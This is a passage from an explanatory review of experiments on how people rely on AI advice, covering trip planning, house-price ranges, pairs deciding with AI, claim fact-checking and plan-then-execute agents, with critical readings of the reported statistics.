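Salimzadeh acknowledges other simplifications. Participants had to treat all constraints as independent and equally important, which they rarely are on real journeys. Traffic can change after someone sets off, so even the "exact" trips would involve some forecasting in real life. The experiment also left out other forms of uncertainty, such as missing data or conflicting information.

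### When the AI's advice is uncertain

In the trip-planning experiment, the person's information became vaguer while the AI remained equally reliable. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the uncertainty of the advice. In its first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from an AI system and could then revise their estimates. Each range extended between 3% and 90% above and below the AI's central estimate.

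People moved less towards the middle of the range when the range was wider (p < 0.001). This was reasonable, since the researchers had placed the middle of wider ranges further from the true price. Together with the Delft results, this finding suggests that people rely more on advice when they are unsure and less when the adviser is unsure. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but designers should not assume that uncertainty always makes people rely on AI more.

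Holstein and colleagues also tested whether the source of uncertainty matters. They told half of the participants that it came from chance variation in house prices, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. The source made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster among participants told about gaps in the AI's knowledge (p = 0.08), but a sample of 80 people is too small to be sure.

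### Does deciding first reduce over-reliance?

Buçinca's team had found that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but Spillner and colleagues found the opposite.

Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI system that was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw the advice immediately, and others had to decide first. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high among people who decided first. The researchers suggest that these people had already spent considerable time on the case and were then more open to the AI's suggestion.

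The Delft experiment may therefore understate or overstate over-reliance in products that show advice immediately. Comparisons between its six groups are more reliable, because everyone followed the same procedure. They could still be misleading if deciding before seeing the advice has a stronger effect on harder tasks, which neither experiment tested.

### Complexity or felt difficulty?

Salimzadeh explains her results partly by how demanding people found the trips, but she reports no ratings of difficulty. Other research suggests this gap is important. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Parkes in which people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, rather than when it was objectively complex.

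Zhang and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how hard it was to choose an answer. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and identify each person's profession from five options. The team measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI advice:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here, a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, a is 1 and difficulty is 0. If answers are split evenly among the five professions, a is 0.2 and difficulty is 1. A biography for which 60% choose the same profession has a difficulty of 0.5.

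People accepted wrong advice much more often on the harder biographies, although these did not have more cues or steps to work through. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction reduced over-reliance for easy biographies but not for the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues think people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against. This could explain why the explanations in the trip-planning task did not prevent over-reliance.

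The pattern did not appear in participants' own accounts. Among the 91 people who answered an optional survey afterwards, those facing harder biographies did not report thinking significantly more about the AI's prediction. Asking the trip planners how much they had considered the advice might therefore have revealed little. But they all chose a route before seeing any advice, so researchers could use those first choices to calculate a similar difficulty score for each trip, and then check whether people switched routes more often because a trip had more constraints or because its best route was harder to identify.

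## Later experiments: pairs of people and tasks with several steps

People often make decisions in groups, as when several doctors plan a patient's treatment. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) gave the trip-planning task to 128 pairs of people. Half of the pairs had 4 constraints to consider and half had 8. In each half, 32 pairs received exact information and 32 received ranges or probabilities for constraints that can change, such as traffic. Each pair planned three trips, with ten possible routes for each, and the AI system was wrong about one trip.

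Each partner first chose a route privately. The partners then shared and discussed their choices in a chat window. After seeing the AI's recommendation, they talked again until they agreed on a route. Unlike participants in the experiment with individuals, they earned no bonus for correct answers.

The table shows the average for each level of complexity across both kinds of information, and for each kind of information across both levels of complexity.

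| Measure | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | Exact | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of private first choices | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of joint final choices | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 483 | 477 | 464 | 500 |
| Part of that time after the first choice | 94 | 100 | 91 | 108 |
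| Reported efficiency of pairs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Complexity and uncertainty both significantly reduced the accuracy of final choices (p < 0.001), but most of the difference existed before the partners discussed the trip. With 8 constraints instead of 4, accuracy was 0.21 lower for first choices and 0.17 lower for final choices. For uncertainty, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.40. These results mainly show that the trips were harder for each person, and are much weaker evidence of what a partner or an AI system adds.

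### Where pairs did better than the AI

Pairs achieved complementary performance with 4 constraints and with exact information, beating people's first choices and the AI's accuracy of 0.67. With 8 constraints or uncertain information, they improved on their first choices but did worse than the AI.

Final choices were slightly more accurate than first choices, by 0.03 with 4 constraints and 0.04 with exact information. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju tested whether the gain differed between groups, but not whether it was above zero. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations, treating each pair as one case, gives a p-value of about 0.1 for 4 constraints and 0.05 for exact information.

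Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that the AI may have an advantage on complex tasks, but its advantage on complex trips came entirely from the uncertain ones. The pairs' average of 0.62 for 8 constraints combines exact and uncertain trips. Pairs with exact information averaged 0.91 across 4 and 8 constraints, so even if they were right every time with 4, they must have averaged at least about 0.82 with 8, well above the AI. Pairs with 8 uncertain constraints can then have averaged no more than about 0.42.

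As in the experiment with individuals, the more complex trips probably contained more uncertainty. The paper's examples of the 4 constraints on simple trips are route length, means of transport, travel time and fare. Its examples of uncertain constraints are weather, traffic, seating capacity and the availability of transport. Only the availability of transport could apply to the constraints listed for simple trips.

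### Agreement with the AI

The paper's abstract links both complexity and uncertainty to more disagreement with the AI, but only uncertainty had a significant effect. For complexity, the agreement fraction fell from 0.56 to 0.51 (p = 0.06).

Because the AI was wrong about one trip in three, a pair that made no mistakes would have an agreement fraction of 0.67. Pairs with exact information came close to this, at 0.65. Pairs with uncertain information agreed with the AI on 0.43 of their trips, or about 1.3 out of 3. Even if all of that agreement was on the two trips with correct advice, they rejected at least a third of the correct recommendations, which is under-reliance. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju do not calculate this, because they left trust and reliance outside the scope of the paper.

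### Advice or discussion?

The gain in accuracy was significantly larger with 8 constraints than with 4 (p = 0.017). Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that the AI's advice helped partners with complex trips by giving them something to discuss.

No pair worked without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of discussion. Two people who disagree can compare reasons and pick the better route without AI advice. The researchers did not analyse the chat messages, which might have shown whether partners changed their minds before or after the advice.

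The gain was larger on complex trips partly because there were more mistakes to correct. With 4 constraints, 24% of first choices were wrong, and the gain of 0.03 is about an eighth of that. With 8 constraints, 45% were wrong, and the gain of 0.07 is about a sixth. Measured this way, pairs corrected similar shares of their mistakes.

### The efficiency result

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju report that pairs were significantly more efficient on complex trips. They define efficiency as performance divided by duration, and Salimzadeh's thesis gives no fuller formula. In the published averages, however, accuracy fell from 0.79 with 4 constraints to 0.62 with 8, while time hardly changed (8.05 and 7.95 minutes). Dividing accuracy by time gives 0.098 correct choices per minute for 4 constraints and 0.078 for 8, which is the opposite of the reported result.

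Averaging each pair's efficiency can give a different figure from calculating efficiency from group averages. The reported result is therefore possible, but only if speed and accuracy went together much more closely on complex trips than on simple ones.

The efficiency figures for first choices are also hard to explain. Uncertainty nearly halved the accuracy of these choices, and the time they took rose from 373 to 392 seconds, but their reported efficiency fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju suggest that working in a group protected individual efficiency, but people made their first choices before discussing the trip. A calculation mistake or an unstated definition of efficiency seems more likely.

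The finding that uncertainty made pairs less efficient is more credible, because it agrees with the published accuracy and times. The researchers also say their results support their prediction that uncertainty would slow pairs down. Pairs did spend 17 seconds longer between their first and final choices (p = 0.01), but their total decision time did not change significantly (p = 0.35).

### Other research on groups

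Unlike the pair study, a 2021 experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues compared groups with the same number of people working alone. The participants did a room-assignment task without AI. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individual when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. The researchers defined complexity by the number of parts in the task and how much they depended on one another. Walsh's *When two heads aren't better than one* explains that efficiency took into account both the time spent and the quality of the result.

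This resembles the efficiency result in the pair study, but Almaatouq's team made a different comparison, between groups and individuals at each level of complexity. In absolute terms, both groups and individuals performed worse on complex tasks.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend. Groups over-relied on the AI more than individuals did, and were not necessarily more accurate. Their decisions were fairer by one criterion, accuracy equality, meaning that accuracy differed less between groups of defendants. They were also more willing to give the AI credit when they got a decision right.

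The Delft pairs had the opposite problem and rejected a lot of correct advice when information was uncertain. But the tasks were different, and the pair study had no individuals for comparison, so it cannot show whether working together caused this.

### Pooled evidence on humans and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, where Almaatouq and Malone work, reports that combinations were more promising when humans alone outperformed AI alone, and when the task was to create something. Combinations often fell short on decision tasks, the kind the Delft group studies.

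The pair study fits this pattern. Pairs achieved complementary performance only where people's first choices were more accurate than the AI. Final accuracy never exceeded first-choice accuracy by more than 0.07, so pairs that started far below the AI did not catch up.

The pooled experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. So they predate the Delft experiments, including two from 2025 in which people worked with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

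### Checking a claim one fact at a time

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) studied decisions that depend on several smaller ones. They asked 233 people to judge ten claims, each made up of three statements that all had to be true for the claim to be true. To confirm a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, for example, participants had to check that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it.

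The AI system used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to split each claim into facts. A second model checked each fact against Wikipedia. The system then combined the results into a final answer, which was right for seven of the ten claims.

The researchers divided participants into four groups, and everyone gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer. The last two columns of the table show averages of the published results for individual claims.

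| Procedure | Accuracy | Agreement | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole claim, then see the AI's answer | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 86% | 34% |
| Judge the whole claim, then see the AI's answer and steps | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 86% | 24% |
| Judge each fact, then see the AI's answer and steps | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 80% | 34% |
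| Judge each fact and rate the documents, then see the AI's answer and steps | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 74% | 32% |

People did best with the simplest procedure, scoring 71%, barely above the AI's 70%. Gaole He and colleagues conclude that working through the facts can help when the AI is misleading. In those cases, people who judged each fact scored 34%, compared with 24% for people who judged the whole claim and then saw the AI's steps. But people who never saw the steps also scored 34%. Judging each fact therefore seems to have offset the harm from showing the AI's steps, without improving on the simplest procedure.

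It also made people more likely to call a claim false. Compared with the simplest procedure, accuracy on the five true claims fell from 75% to 63%, while accuracy on the five false claims rose from 66% to 69%. Checking three facts separately gives a person three chances to find a problem. Two of the AI's three mistakes were false claims that it called true, so people who answered "false" more readily would seem better at detecting bad advice. On the third mistake, a true claim that the AI called false, accuracy fell from 33% to 15%.

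Missing evidence may have contributed. For one true claim, about a Native American chief, the documents did not contain enough information to verify one of the three facts, though the AI still gave the right answer. Accuracy on this claim was 80% with the simplest procedure but 50% among people who judged each fact. This is only one claim, but it involves missing information, a form of uncertainty that the trip-planning experiments left out.

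The researchers asked the fourth group to rate how useful each document was, hoping this would make people more careful. Instead, the rating task increased mental load, and this group had the lowest accuracy.

He and colleagues also split the people who judged each fact into two halves by how accurate those judgments were. The more accurate half did better on the whole claims (0.70 against 0.58) and had a higher RAIR (0.59 against 0.41). The researchers interpret this as a benefit of considering the steps carefully, but people who are good at checking facts will also be good at checking claims made of those facts. Even the more accurate half did no better on the whole claims than the average person using the simplest procedure.

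The procedure had no significant effect on trust at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.017, which they made stricter because they tested three hypotheses. People's general tendency to trust such systems predicted their trust much better than the procedure did.

This experiment varied the decision procedure, while every group judged the same ten claims from the same documents. Asking for three extra judgements raises coordinative complexity under the 2023 review's scoring system. But participants could check each fact independently, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to tasks whose steps depend on one another.

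### Agents that plan and then act

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied tasks whose steps depended on one another. They tested AI agents, which not only give advice but also use software tools to carry out tasks. The agent, based on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm. All actions were simulated.

The 248 participants each worked on six everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could supervise its execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. People supervising execution could approve each action, ask for a different one, or specify one themselves. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

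| Task | Risk | Initial plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Faulty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | Faulty | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Book a TV repair | High | Faulty | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Change an alarm | Low | Correct | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Book flights | Low | Correct | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
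| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Involvement made no significant difference on average, but it clearly affected particular tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few succeeded. Those who could only supervise execution never succeeded, because they could not add the missing step.

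The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could correct this when they supervised the execution. In the alarm task, the plan was also correct, and editing it made the results significantly worse.

The researchers also asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called trust "calibrated" when a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. The average calibration score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, about what people would score by trusting every plan, since half of the initial plans were correct. For each faulty plan, at least 79% of the people who could not edit the plans trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required.

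People saw the agent's plan without first making their own, so this experiment has no equivalent of RAIR or RSR. The setup resembles the use of many AI products, where the system produces a draft and the person decides whether to change it.

The tasks differed in risk, complexity and the quality of the initial plan, but the researchers did not vary these separately. All three high-risk tasks had faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones. Gaole He and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in a task trusted the plan less and got worse results, but plan quality could explain part of this. The risk categories came from a pilot study in which only nine people rated the risk of relying on the assistant for each task. Their ratings may have reflected the assistant's mistakes as well as the stakes of the task.

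Gaole He and colleagues used the idea of component complexity from the 2023 review to choose three simple and three complex tasks, counting the actions and named concepts in each. They did not test whether complexity affected the results, and such a test would have been hard to interpret because two of the three complex tasks were also high-risk and had faulty plans. Giving some participants a correct plan and others a faulty plan for the same task would have separated plan quality from both risk and complexity.
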